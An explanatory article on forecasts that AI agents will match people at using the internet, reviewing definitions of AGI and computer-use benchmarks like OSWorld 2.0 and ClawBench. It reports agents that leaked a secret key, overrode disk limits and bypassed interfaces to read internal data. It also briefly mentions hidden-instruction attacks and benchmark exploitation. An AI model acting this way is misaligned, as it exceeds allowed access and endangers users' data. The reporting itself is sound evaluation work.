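# Forecasts that AI will use the internet as well as people, and how they have fared

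## What the forecast claims

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot can tell you which flights leave for Lisbon on Friday, while an agent can open the airline's website, pick a flight, type in your name and pay. *Agentic Web* (2025), a paper on how such software could change the web, similarly describes agents as perceiving their surroundings, reasoning, and acting on their own towards goals that a user has set. A computer-use agent is one that works through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

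Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness (or scaffolding). 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article that the career-advice nonprofit updated in October 2026, describes how the two work together. The user states a goal and the model makes a plan. The model carries out the first step with a tool, such as a browser, the harness stores the result in memory, and the model revises the plan. This cycle repeats until the model reaches the goal or finds that it can't.

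The forecast is that within about five years AI agents will do anything on the internet that a capable person can. Many who make it see this as a step towards, or part of, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The five-year wording has no single identifiable source, and the claim circulates in several forms that differ more than they first seem to.

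80,000 Hours extrapolates current trends to a "digital worker" that could do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a broader claim in March 2025, when he told reporters that he expected AI with all of people's complicated capabilities in five to ten years (Fortune, 2025). His co-founder Shane Legg said in an interview that cognitive jobs people do remotely by computer are the most exposed (Business Today, 2025). His claim is about which jobs AI will affect first, and only loosely about when. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI assistants could replace search engines and browsers within three to five years, as TechSpot reported. This forecast concerns people's habits, so it could come true with fairly mediocre agents if shops rebuilt their websites to let agents deal directly with the shops' software, or fail despite excellent agents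 if people still liked using their browsers.

### The first attempt

The ambition behind today's forecast is nearly ten years old, though it did not originally come with a date. On 5 December 2016 OpenAI, then a nonprofit in its first year, released Universe, a platform on which AI programs could practise using a computer. According to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), the programs took in the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse clicks. Universe had more than a thousand games and also web browsers, and one group of tasks, World of Bits, consisted of chores such as filling in online forms and using a web calendar. Quartz described the goal as software that could do any new task on a computer, and noted that researchers could use the platform to compare machines with people.

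Programs on Universe learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a reward. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Quartz that a suitable task is impossible for current techniques but lets the program get started and then improve smoothly. The video game Pong fitted that description, and a program could master it in under ten minutes. Websites mostly didn't fit. Suppose a booking form gives a reward only when the whole booking goes through, which takes ten correct actions, and an untrained program picks at random among twenty possible clicks each time. It will hit the right sequence about once in ten trillion attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web agent at OpenAI, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that the rewards were too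 sparse and the project came "way too early".

For *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites. The team stored the web traffic so that it could replay an approximate copy of each site offline, then trained agents through imitation of the recordings and reinforcement learning. The agents completed a range of the tasks, but the team concluded that the gap between agents and humans "remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

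Pretraining changed this. Training on a good part of the internet gives a language model some information about what a checkout page is for, so its first attempts sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the behavior that worked. Karpathy says in the interview with Patel that the language model had to come first. OpenAI staff describe their later product, ChatGPT agent, in the same terms. Its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2". According to The Decoder, Issa Fulford of the development team told an interviewer that the model must be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning starts. Her colleague Casey Chu guessed that training used roughly 100,000 times more computing power than in 2017, though he said he didn't know the exact figure.

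Pretraining does not teach a model everything people know about using web pages. Researchers at Stanford who built a web agent called NNetNav had to prune pointless sequences from its practice runs, such as opening a dropdown menu and clicking it again to close it. One of the researchers told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people have strong built-in expectations about how websites work and that models typically lack them.

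### "As capably as people"

Most of the disagreement about whether the forecast is on course comes from this phrase, because people fill it in differently.

The forecast's meaning depends on which people the AI is compared with. An ordinary internet user is a fair standard for booking a train but a very low one for preparing a tax return, which most people do badly or pay someone else to do. It also depends on what the agent does on a website. If it finds the wrong information, the user has to look again, but buying, applying or cancelling changes something in the world, sometimes permanently. Emma Brunskill, then a reinforcement-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, raised this concern about Universe on the day it launched. She told MIT Technology Review that learning by error means making lots of errors, and that in education or health care somebody else has to live with them.

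The claim also depends on how long the tasks take. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggests in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that people compare AI systems with experts who have a limited time, instead of treating AGI as a single threshold. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in images and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Online tasks can be divided by length in the same way. People do both five-minute errands and five-day projects online, and an agent could be good at the errands for years before it was any use for the projects.

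One reason 80,000 Hours gives for expecting sudden progress is that a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise an agent's chance of finishing a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. The article's example is booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. At 90% per step, an agent gets through 20 steps about 12% of the time; at 99%, about 82%. The argument is reasonable, but by the same formula, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes a 200-step task only about 13% of the time. The formula is too harsh in one respect, since an agent that notices a mistake can often go back and fix it, though not always after making a payment.

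An agent that can do something once may be far from doing it reliably. According to 80,000 Hours, leading models in September 2026 had a 50% success rate on technical tasks that take human experts more than 16 hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take about three hours. These were programming, machine-learning and security tasks, not errands on websites, and an 80% success rate is still well below what most people would accept from a travel agent.

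Forecasters seldom mention cost or speed, which makes "can do" a loose standard. 80,000 Hours estimates that a user willing to pay 100,000 times more to have the model think for far longer could get capabilities about two years early. A forecast that allows any budget could therefore come true well before the capability was useful to most people. Speed is less clear-cut, because an agent that takes all night to fill in a form would be useless to someone at a ticket counter but fine for someone who can leave it running overnight.

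The last ambiguity is whether the forecast covers dealing with other people. It has to if it is about online work, but not if it is only about using websites. A lot of what a capable person does online is writing to someone, waiting, and dealing with an answer that doesn't quite fit the question. 80,000 Hours lists coordination with "a large team of complicated humans" among the reasons AI still can't do most jobs.

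### Three versions of the claim

Different answers to these questions give dozens of possible forecasts. Three are enough to sort most of the evidence.

1. The weak version: agents complete short online errands at least as often as ordinary internet users do. The errands take a person minutes and may include a simple purchase or booking. An example is finding a hotel in Leeds for under £120 with free cancellation and reserving it. A possible test is a few hundred such errands on copied websites, where the experimenters can inspect whether the right reservation exists, with ordinary users attempting the same errands under the same rules.

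2. The middle version: agents handle the online work that a competent office worker gets through in anything from an hour to a day or two. They do it on live and unfamiliar websites, write to other people where necessary, take about as long and cost about as much as the worker, and are dependable enough that nobody has to watch. An example is arranging a meeting for eight people in four cities: settling the date by email, booking travel within a budget, chasing the one person who never replies, and rebooking when an airline cancels. To test it, one could give agents and experienced assistants the same assignments with real accounts and real money, and ask judges who don't know which is which to count the finished assignments and the mistakes that someone had to repair.

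3. The strong version: agents can take almost any job that people do entirely through a computer, learn it in the post, and hold it for months at a professional's standard without costing more. An example is keeping a small company's books remotely, from the confusion of the first week to the year-end accounts. A test would need employers to fill matched posts with agents and with professionals for six months or more, and to compare the results.

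The weak version is by far the easiest to check because it can be tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers can compare an agent's score with a human baseline, the score that people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions. Those conditions affect the comparison, since hurried volunteers are easier to beat than people spending their own money. A benchmark for the strong version would be slow and expensive, and the agents in it would be out of date by the time anyone finished it. Most of the available numbers therefore measure something close to the weak version, though it is tempting to read them as evidence for the other versions.

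Success on the most demanding of the three versions also doesn't guarantee success on the others, because AI's abilities are uneven. 80,000 Hours credits AI models with solving long-open problems in mathematics, but says the same models remain unreliable and are worse at messy tasks that involve a lot of context. A proof of an old conjecture is therefore very weak evidence that a system can get a refund from an airline.

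### How this relates to AGI

Skill on the internet matters to the argument about AGI because much paid work is now done on a computer. 80,000 Hours estimates that white-collar wages make up very roughly a quarter of world output. The forecast doesn't cover nursing, building or laboratory work. *AI 2030*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, expects digital services, knowledge and analysis to become abundant by 2030, while slower processes hold back experimental fields. For instance, the drugs that regulators will approve by then are already in development.

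Whether the strong version would count as AGI depends on the definition. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months. That is nearly the same as the strong version. The guide also gives the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". The charter makes no exception for physical work, so on a literal reading an agent could do every remote job and still not qualify as AGI.

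*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets its standard as the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to jobs. It measures this by adapting the tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% against 57% for GPT-5 (2025). Some items bear directly on using a computer, such as the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer, which belong to the speed domain, where both models got 3 of the 10 points. Others, such as keeping a musical beat, have little to do with most online work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they don't measure specialised job know-how and that their score does not directly predict automation.

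A system could therefore satisfy either idea without the other. An agent could do all online work and miss a few points on rhythm, which hardly matters. The opposite case is more of a problem, because a system could in principle score 100% before anyone had seen it complete a task unaided. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, points out that the approach based on human tests excludes autonomous agency, and that the definition doesn't settle whether performing well when prompted is enough.

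Both the definitions and the forecast depend on memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. Karpathy likewise complained to Patel that you can't just tell these systems something and expect them to remember it. He thinks of an agent as an employee or an intern, and an intern who forgets yesterday's instructions is little help. GPT-5 is more than a year old now, but in October 2026 80,000 Hours still counted the inability to learn continually among the biggest weaknesses of current systems. It also said that more pretraining and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) might get far enough without a breakthrough. If that is right, good notes in the harness could stand in for learning. Memory matters a great deal for the strong version of the forecast but fairly little for the weak one, because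 booking a hotel requires no learning on the job, whereas a bookkeeper spends much of the first month finding out how the company does things.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes measuring intelligence by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. It rejects the well-educated adult as a standard on the grounds that human cognition isn't general in any meaningful way. The proposal is useful here even if one doesn't accept that argument. High scores on familiar kinds of website are poor evidence of how well an agent will do when it first uses unfamiliar software, which an experimenter could test directly by writing new software for it to use.

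### Dates and terms

A forecast date is hard to interpret without the probability attached to it. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2025 Hassabis thought AGI was "probably 3–5 years away". Two months later, Fortune reported his estimate as five to ten years. He may have changed his mind, or he may have given the near end of his expectations on one occasion and the whole range on the other.

Careful forecasters avoid this by giving a median date, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 80,000 Hours article puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, so its median falls before then. Someone whose median is 2031 thinks there is an even chance that the event comes later, so its absence in 2032 would count only slightly against the forecast. Judging whether a person's medians are any good requires a series of such forecasts.

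The forecast also needs resolution criteria, which are conditions fixed in advance that decide whether it came true. For the weak version, they might require some publicly available agent, by the end of 2031, to complete at least as many of 300 unpublished errands as a group of 100 adults who use the internet daily. The agent would get one attempt and a spending limit of a few dollars per errand, with no human help after the first instruction. Each of these conditions can change the result. Counting the best of five attempts, or letting a person step in at the login page, could move the date of the first success by a year or more.

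## Tests on copied websites and desktops

Researchers already run tests that resemble such a trial, but mostly on imitation websites or virtual desktops. A virtual desktop is a complete computer that runs as software inside another one. The experimenters decide what the website or desktop contains at the start and can inspect all of it at the end. Most published scores for computer-use agents come from these controlled tests.

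### How a controlled test works

Suppose the task is to move a restaurant booking from Friday to Saturday. Before each attempt, the experimenters load a saved copy of the whole environment, in which the restaurant's site has a booking in the user's name for Friday at eight and a free table on Saturday. Reloading the copy ensures that changes made in one attempt can't affect the next. For *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also locked the software versions, configuration files and startup scripts.

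The agent then gets an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Move my Friday dinner to Saturday, same time". The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with one or more actions, such as clicking a point 640 pixels across and 400 down and then typing. The harness carries them out, waits for the page to react and takes another screenshot. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* that standard test software takes two to three seconds to get from an action to the next screenshot, mostly because of a fixed two-second pause in the code. This loop repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps. The limit is often 100 steps for short tasks and 500 for long ones.

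Finally, a program checks that the restaurant's database has a Saturday booking at eight and no longer has the Friday one. It ignores the agent's own report of success and which buttons the agent pressed, so an odd route to the right result earns full credit. This kind of check doesn't suit some results, such as whether an email has the right tone. For those, experimenters usually have a second language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions.

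### How agents passed the human score on OSWorld

Two benchmarks made this method standard. Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in 2023, with working imitations of a shop, a forum and other kinds of site. Their best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. A year later Tianbao Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, which gives the agent a full Linux desktop. The best model completed 12.24% of those tasks, and people completed 72.36%. OSWorld became so widely used as a test of computer use that the scenario *AI 2027* included a forecast of its scores.

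OSWorld is less of an internet test than its role in these debates suggests. Most teams now run 361 of its 369 tasks, leaving out eight that depend on Google Drive. According to *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), only 46 of the 361 take place in the Chrome browser, 93 involve several programs, and the rest are mostly about spreadsheets, slides, documents and image editing.

By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported 83.4% for Claude, 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.4% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three had passed the human score. By 7 August the top score had risen to 90.2%, achieved by an agent called Intelligence-Indeed, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table.

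The 72.36% that these agents beat is the score of computer science students who were comfortable with computers but had not seen the tasks before, and often had not used the programs either. They took a median of 112 seconds per task. Their score is a decent measure of how well a competent young person does on a first attempt with unfamiliar software. An accountant would presumably do better on the spreadsheet tasks, and a typical internet user might do worse on most tasks. The students also did the tasks before they were corrected, so some of Opus 4.8's eleven-point lead may come from the corrections. Measuring how much would require testing a new group of people on the corrected tasks.

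The bigger problem is that a high score here implies little about longer work. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, that scored 80.5% on OSWorld-Verified, well above the students. On the successor benchmark, with a limit of 150 steps, the same agent completed three of the 108 tasks (2.8%).

### OSWorld 2.0

The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators described the successor in the paper *OSWORLD 2.0* (June 2026). The new version has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the tasks in the first version. The agent works with ordinary desktop programs and 31 imitation web services, including email, a bank, a team chat and a visa application portal.

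One workflow is an expense claim. The agent has to find the right account codes in a PDF of the company's rules and then fill in an old-fashioned claims portal. The amounts are in a messy pile of receipts, the matching payments are in the bank account, and the employee's details are only in an earlier report. A new email can change what the agent should claim while it is working. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent should stop and ask.

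The user here is another language model, which answers questions only from a limited set of facts that the researchers give it about the task. The messages that arrive in the middle of a task are scripted too. Both features are an advance on tests in which nothing changes while the AI works, but they play a smaller part than the description might suggest. By the researchers' own labels, the environment changes during the work in ten of the 108 workflows, and six depend on knowing when to consult the user.

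The average workflow has about 27 checkpoints. For an expense claim, these might include the right total, account code and attachments. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model awards about 12% of the points. Before release, two people completed every workflow to make sure it was possible.

The team tested seven families of models with up to 500 steps. Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the workflows in full and passing 54.8% of the checkpoints on average. It ran at its highest reasoning setting and could send several actions at once. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the workflows.

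Agents completed fewer of the longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of those that take a person under 45 minutes. No model exceeded 10% on those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none in this comparison completed any that take longer. Among short workflows, however, the time a person needs was a poor guide to difficulty for the agents. Of the workflows that a skilled person finishes within half an hour, only about one in nine was easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. The researchers conclude that time horizons, which METR measured mainly on software tasks, carry over only partly to general computer use.

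The main results for OSWorld 2.0 include no human completion rate, so they can't show whether agents match people. Two annotators completed each workflow, but they were checking the test. An office worker seeing the expense claim task for the first time would probably miss a few of its 27 checkpoints too. A newer benchmark, OS-Omni, compares agents with people on six platforms, including Windows and Android. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, reports that agents still lag significantly behind people on its long tasks.

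### How the agents failed

The agents could click, type and write code well enough, but they mostly failed at keeping track of what was going on. In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was busy with another request, and a later message changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the spreadsheet instead of adding new ones. Opus 4.7 left the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted the form without the required financial evidence, although they could have asked the user for it.

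Other failures occurred because agents see the screen as a series of still screenshots. On one travel site, an advertisement drifted across the page. The agent saw the close button in its screenshot and aimed correctly, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. A person closes such a pop-up without thinking. In a different kind of failure, agents working from an engineering drawing built a support bracket that looked plausible but had the wrong dimensions.

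The models also rarely checked their work. Finding and fixing mistakes made up less than 7% of the activity of each model the team examined. In the expense claim, the agent read the rules, matched the bank charges and submitted a report that could still contain wrong fields or lack documents.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 122 genuine failures on older, shorter benchmarks by cause and found something similar. The most common cause, at about 30%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Execution errors, such as clicking the wrong thing, made up only 14%.

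Some successful runs would also worry an employer. OSWorld 2.0 describes an agent that uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key, and another that noticed it had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the workflows, for instance by reading an application's internal data through the browser. On a real bank's website, such a shortcut could look like an attack.

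### Full completion and partial score

An OSWorld 2.0 result consists of two numbers. The partial score is the average share of points an agent earns on each workflow, and full completion is the percentage of workflows on which it earns every point. On a set of ten workflows, an agent that finishes five and earns no points on the others scores 50% on both measures, while an agent that earns four-fifths of the points on all ten has a partial score of 80% and full completion of 0%. Which agent is more useful depends on whether somebody is there to complete the work. Epoch AI uses full completion for its chart of the benchmark. Full completion is also the better measure here because the forecast is about agents doing what people do, although it counts one wrong digit as total failure.

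OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. This score isn't comparable with the 20.6% from June, because Steel.dev, a site that tracks such results, lists the 72.6% as a partial score on an offline subset of the tasks. The closest June figure is therefore 54.8%, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

Full completion rates have also risen a lot. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), a November paper, quotes Anthropic's own results for two later models, 48.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran them on a revision it calls OSWorld 2.1, which changed both the task files and the harness, so the rise from 20.6% can't be attributed entirely to better models. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, claims 28.25% for its agent Sai, according to Steel.dev. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% for the largest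 Qwen-CUA model.

| System | Who reported the result | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | *OSWORLD 2.0* | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWORLD 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | Its makers, in *Qwen-CUA* | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| Simular Sai | Simular, via Steel.dev | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (offline subset) | OpenAI | – | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (revised tasks) | Anthropic, via *NorthCUA Technical Report* | 42.8% | 80.7% |
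| Claude Opus 5.5 (revised tasks) | Anthropic, via *NorthCUA Technical Report* | 48.7% | 81.8% |

Sai's partial score is almost the same as Astra's, so Astra might also finish about 28% of workflows, but models with similar partial scores can differ in how many workflows they complete. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal partial scores in June, yet Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the workflows and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. All the results from Qwen-CUA-Max down come from the companies that make the systems. They support the view that full completion has roughly doubled since June, though changes in the test leave a wide margin of error. They also lag a little behind the newest models, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

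### Why finishing is so much harder than getting most of the way

The pⁿ formula from the hotel-booking example explains part of the gap between the two columns. An agent that has a 95% chance of completing each of 27 independent steps would finish about 25% of its workflows (0.95²⁷), although its average partial score would be 95%. It would need about 97.5% per step to finish half of its workflows and 99.6% to finish nine in ten.

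The published scores show that steps are not independent in practice. If Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints with an independent probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one workflow in eleven million, but it completed one in five. It must have passed nearly all the checkpoints in some workflows and failed most of them in others.

Workflows differ in difficulty, and an agent that understands a program well tends to get every step in it right. Errors also spread, so misreading a receipt at the start can make the total, the match with the bank charge and the final report all wrong. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *LongHorizon-Harness* that the agent itself usually judges whether a step succeeded. If it wrongly decides that a step is done, it records that in its notes and builds on the mistake.

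An agent can offset its errors by repairing them, and Ma and colleagues wrote a harness meant to catch errors early enough for that. One copy of the model keeps a list of what is finished and sets the next piece of work, a second does that piece without the history of earlier steps, and a third inspects the result but cannot change it. On 34 of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, the harness raised Opus 4.7's full completion rate from 20.0% to 34.3%. The harness could also hand work to a command line, so some of the gain may come from better tools. Still, the model was the same, so its error rate per step is not a constant that one could use in a formula.

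Repeated runs provide more evidence that failures are not random. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from the first OSWorld, at its low reasoning setting. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs and on six tasks in none. About 87% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, only about one task in 30,000 would have failed all five times. Users therefore gain almost nothing by telling the agent to retry a difficult task.

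80,000 Hours argues that a small gain in reliability can suddenly make long tasks possible. This argument is strongest when errors are independent. When errors cluster, progress depends more on fixing particular weaknesses, such as missing a message that arrives halfway through, and each fix helps with only some tasks. But the effect doesn't vanish. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the partial score rose by half and full completion more than doubled, and a change in the tasks is unlikely to account for all of that.

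### Office software and personal errands

*SaaS-Bench*, a separately built benchmark, tests agents on 23 real open-source business applications for work such as project management, accounting and healthcare administration. The researchers run the applications on their own machines and fill them with invented or public data. Agents can use only the browser, not the underlying databases. Of the 106 tasks, 99 involve at least two applications, and most take more than 100 steps. The best models, Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each fully completed four tasks (3.8%). Opus 4.7 also had the highest partial score, 43.9%.

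Agents did far better on personal errands in *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026). It cloned 17 consumer services, including a bank, an airline and a food-delivery app, and filled them with the digital life of Michael Scott, a character in the television comedy *The Office*. He has 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions, and his records are consistent across services, so a trip he took to Philadelphia appears in his bookings, bank account, calendar and messages. The 184 tasks come from requests that people made in an online community for users of a personal agent. They include sending a friend a hundred dollars after checking that she is among his contacts, and working out whether he can afford two Caribbean holidays four weeks apart. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of the tasks, but only 36% of those that involve seven or more applications.

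Opus 4.6 was in both studies, and it completed 1.9% of the tasks in SaaS-Bench. The same model can therefore look almost useless or moderately good, depending on the task. It averaged 257 steps per task on the business software and about 46 on the errands. The errands also had fewer conditions to meet, 6.5 on average, and the agent could use a command line as well as the screen. The errands are close to the weak version of the forecast set out earlier, and the business tasks are a good part of the way to the middle version. The gap between 55% and 2% roughly indicates how much harder the business tasks were for models from the first half of 2026.

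Both sets of scores are now old. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on a representative sample of 38 of the errands, and it met 93.6% of the conditions at its highest reasoning setting. Opus 4.6 had met 81.8% on the full set. These are partial scores from slightly different set-ups, but they suggest that short personal errands on copied sites will soon be too easy to tell the best agents apart.

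### Scoring errors

These scores are accurate only if the benchmarks' checks are right. Dong and colleagues had two language models and two groups of people review 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was impossible. For example, WebArena had failed an agent that correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top posts about books, and one OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

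The share of wrong verdicts was 21.7% for WebArena and 17.5% for OSWorld, on samples of only 23 and 57 attempts. The reviewers' individual estimates ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 attempts that all of them labelled. Wrong verdicts clearly occur, but their rate is uncertain. They are also avoidable, since the same review found none among 24 failures on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks that checks specific database records.

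The correction is modest for agents with middling scores. If about 11% of recorded failures were really successes, an agent that scored 60% would have completed about 64% of the tasks. The correction matters more for the best agents, because genuine failures become rarer as agents improve, while the broken tasks remain. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stopped at exactly 91.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks. They may all have failed the same few hard tasks, but faulty checks would produce the same pattern.

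Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their correction can only raise scores. Checkers can also pass bad work. The OSWorld 2.0 team give the example of a task that requires the shortest walking route, where a checker that looks only at the places along the way would pass a driving route. They used people and other AI agents to search for such loopholes before release. It isn't known how many wrong passes there are in older benchmarks such as WebArena, so it isn't clear whether published scores are too low or too high overall.

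### Speed and cost

Aggarwal and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which agents took longer than people on the first OSWorld. In their own tests, they ran 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning setting on the same machines, and timed each task from when the agent received its instruction. Claude Opus 5 at a low setting averaged 86 seconds per OSWorld task and scored 87.6%. GPT-6 Astra at a low setting took 90 seconds and scored 90.8%. The students' median was 112 seconds, so the fastest good agents are now about as quick as people on short desktop tasks, and possibly quicker. The comparison is inexact because the students did all 369 original tasks and the agents did a selection of 50.

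Other agents with similar scores were much slower. Kimi K3, an open model, nearly matched Astra's score at its maximum setting but took 444 seconds per task. Less thinking didn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, took 492 seconds at its low setting and 268 at medium, because at low it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Astra's average also rose, from 90 to 99 seconds, when Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between action and screenshot to a few hundredths of a second. It would choose "Save As", get a screenshot taken before the dialog box had opened, and need another.

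On 52 of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows, Astra at its highest setting took about 21 minutes per task and had a partial score of 76.9%. OpenAI's simulation put the time at roughly 40 minutes per task. Both times are well below the median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person on the full set, but the agent doesn't save a person the whole 1.6 hours if it misses about a quarter of the points, because someone has to find out what is missing.

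Cost should be counted per finished workflow for the same reason. In June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 and completed 20.6% of workflows, or about $350 per finished workflow. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt and close to $200 per finished workflow. Simular says Sai cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.25%, which comes to about $56 per finished workflow. That figure rests on the company's own claim and leaves out the cost of checking which workflows were finished. Even so, at that price cost is no longer the main obstacle for work that takes a professional an hour and a half.

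### What the copies leave out

OSWorld 2.0 uses websites built for the test to avoid layouts that change, blocks on automated visitors, and account histories that nobody can reproduce. Removing these makes sense in an experiment, but an agent working for a real user will meet all of them. An agent could therefore score 100% on a copied airline site and still fail the real site's check for robots.

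The simulated users in these tests are unusually helpful. They are always available, answer at once from facts that the experimenters have chosen, and never forget the question. The tests have no suppliers who dispute invoices or hotels that answer a different question from the one they were asked, and a test that fits into an afternoon can't include a colleague who takes four days to reply. The middle version of the forecast includes a good deal of work that involves such difficulties.

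Experimenters can also undo an agent's mistakes. If it sends the hundred dollars to the wrong friend, they reload the saved copy. Copied sites have few people trying to cheat an agent, for instance by hiding instructions for it in a web page. According to The Decoder, Google offers companies two safeguards for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One makes the agent get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, and the other halts it when the system detects hidden instructions. Such safeguards take time and sometimes stop legitimate work, and scores from a protected copy don't reflect either effect.

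The choice of tasks further narrows what these tests cover. Jang and colleagues started with 2,749 requests and dropped duplicates, requests that needed an application they hadn't cloned, and requests that no virtual machine could satisfy, such as phoning someone's mother. The copies are also public, so developers can train on them, deliberately or not. The OSWorld 2.0 team warn that agents may over time learn to exploit quirks of the copied sites.

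Tests on the live internet, such as ClawBench, include the changing pages and robot checks that copied sites leave out. But they generally avoid sites that require a login or personal information, as Jang and colleagues point out, and those are the sites where people bank, book and shop.

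## Tests on the live internet and agents in everyday use

On real websites, agents have to deal with changing layouts, robot checks, and forms that may reject a phone number because it lacks a country code. Many sites also require customers to open an account and confirm it by email before they can place an order.

Tests on the live web are hard to repeat. *Back to Basics* (October 2026), a paper on web agents, uses only 536 of the 643 tasks in an older benchmark called WebVoyager. Of the tasks it leaves out, 48 were impossible, 43 were on a site that blocked the researchers' network, and 16 had out-of-date wording. The researchers also moved the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years because the original dates had passed. Robot checks became more frequent as they sent more requests from one IP address, so a live-web score can depend partly on how fast researchers send requests.

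### How ClawBench tests real errands

Most live-web benchmarks only test whether agents can look things up, and mistakes there do no harm. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in April 2026, gave agents 153 everyday buying, booking and application tasks on 144 live platforms. The task ideas came from people who listed websites they regularly use and suggested things they would do there. One task, described on the project's software page (NAIL Group, *ClawBench*), is to order one Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the home address, with the note "no peanuts". The agent gets 30 minutes, a disposable email account and a file with an invented person's details.

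The experimenters can't let agents place hundreds of real orders, so they block the request containing the order, which the browser sends when a customer presses "Place order". For each task, a human annotator first did the errand and identified this final request. When an agent attempts the task, software in the browser lets the earlier traffic through, then captures the final request and stops it from reaching the site. Zhang and colleagues also looked for accidental purchases among the 177,687 other requests that could have changed something on a server. They found 464 containing suspicious words such as "checkout", and none had committed the agent to anything.

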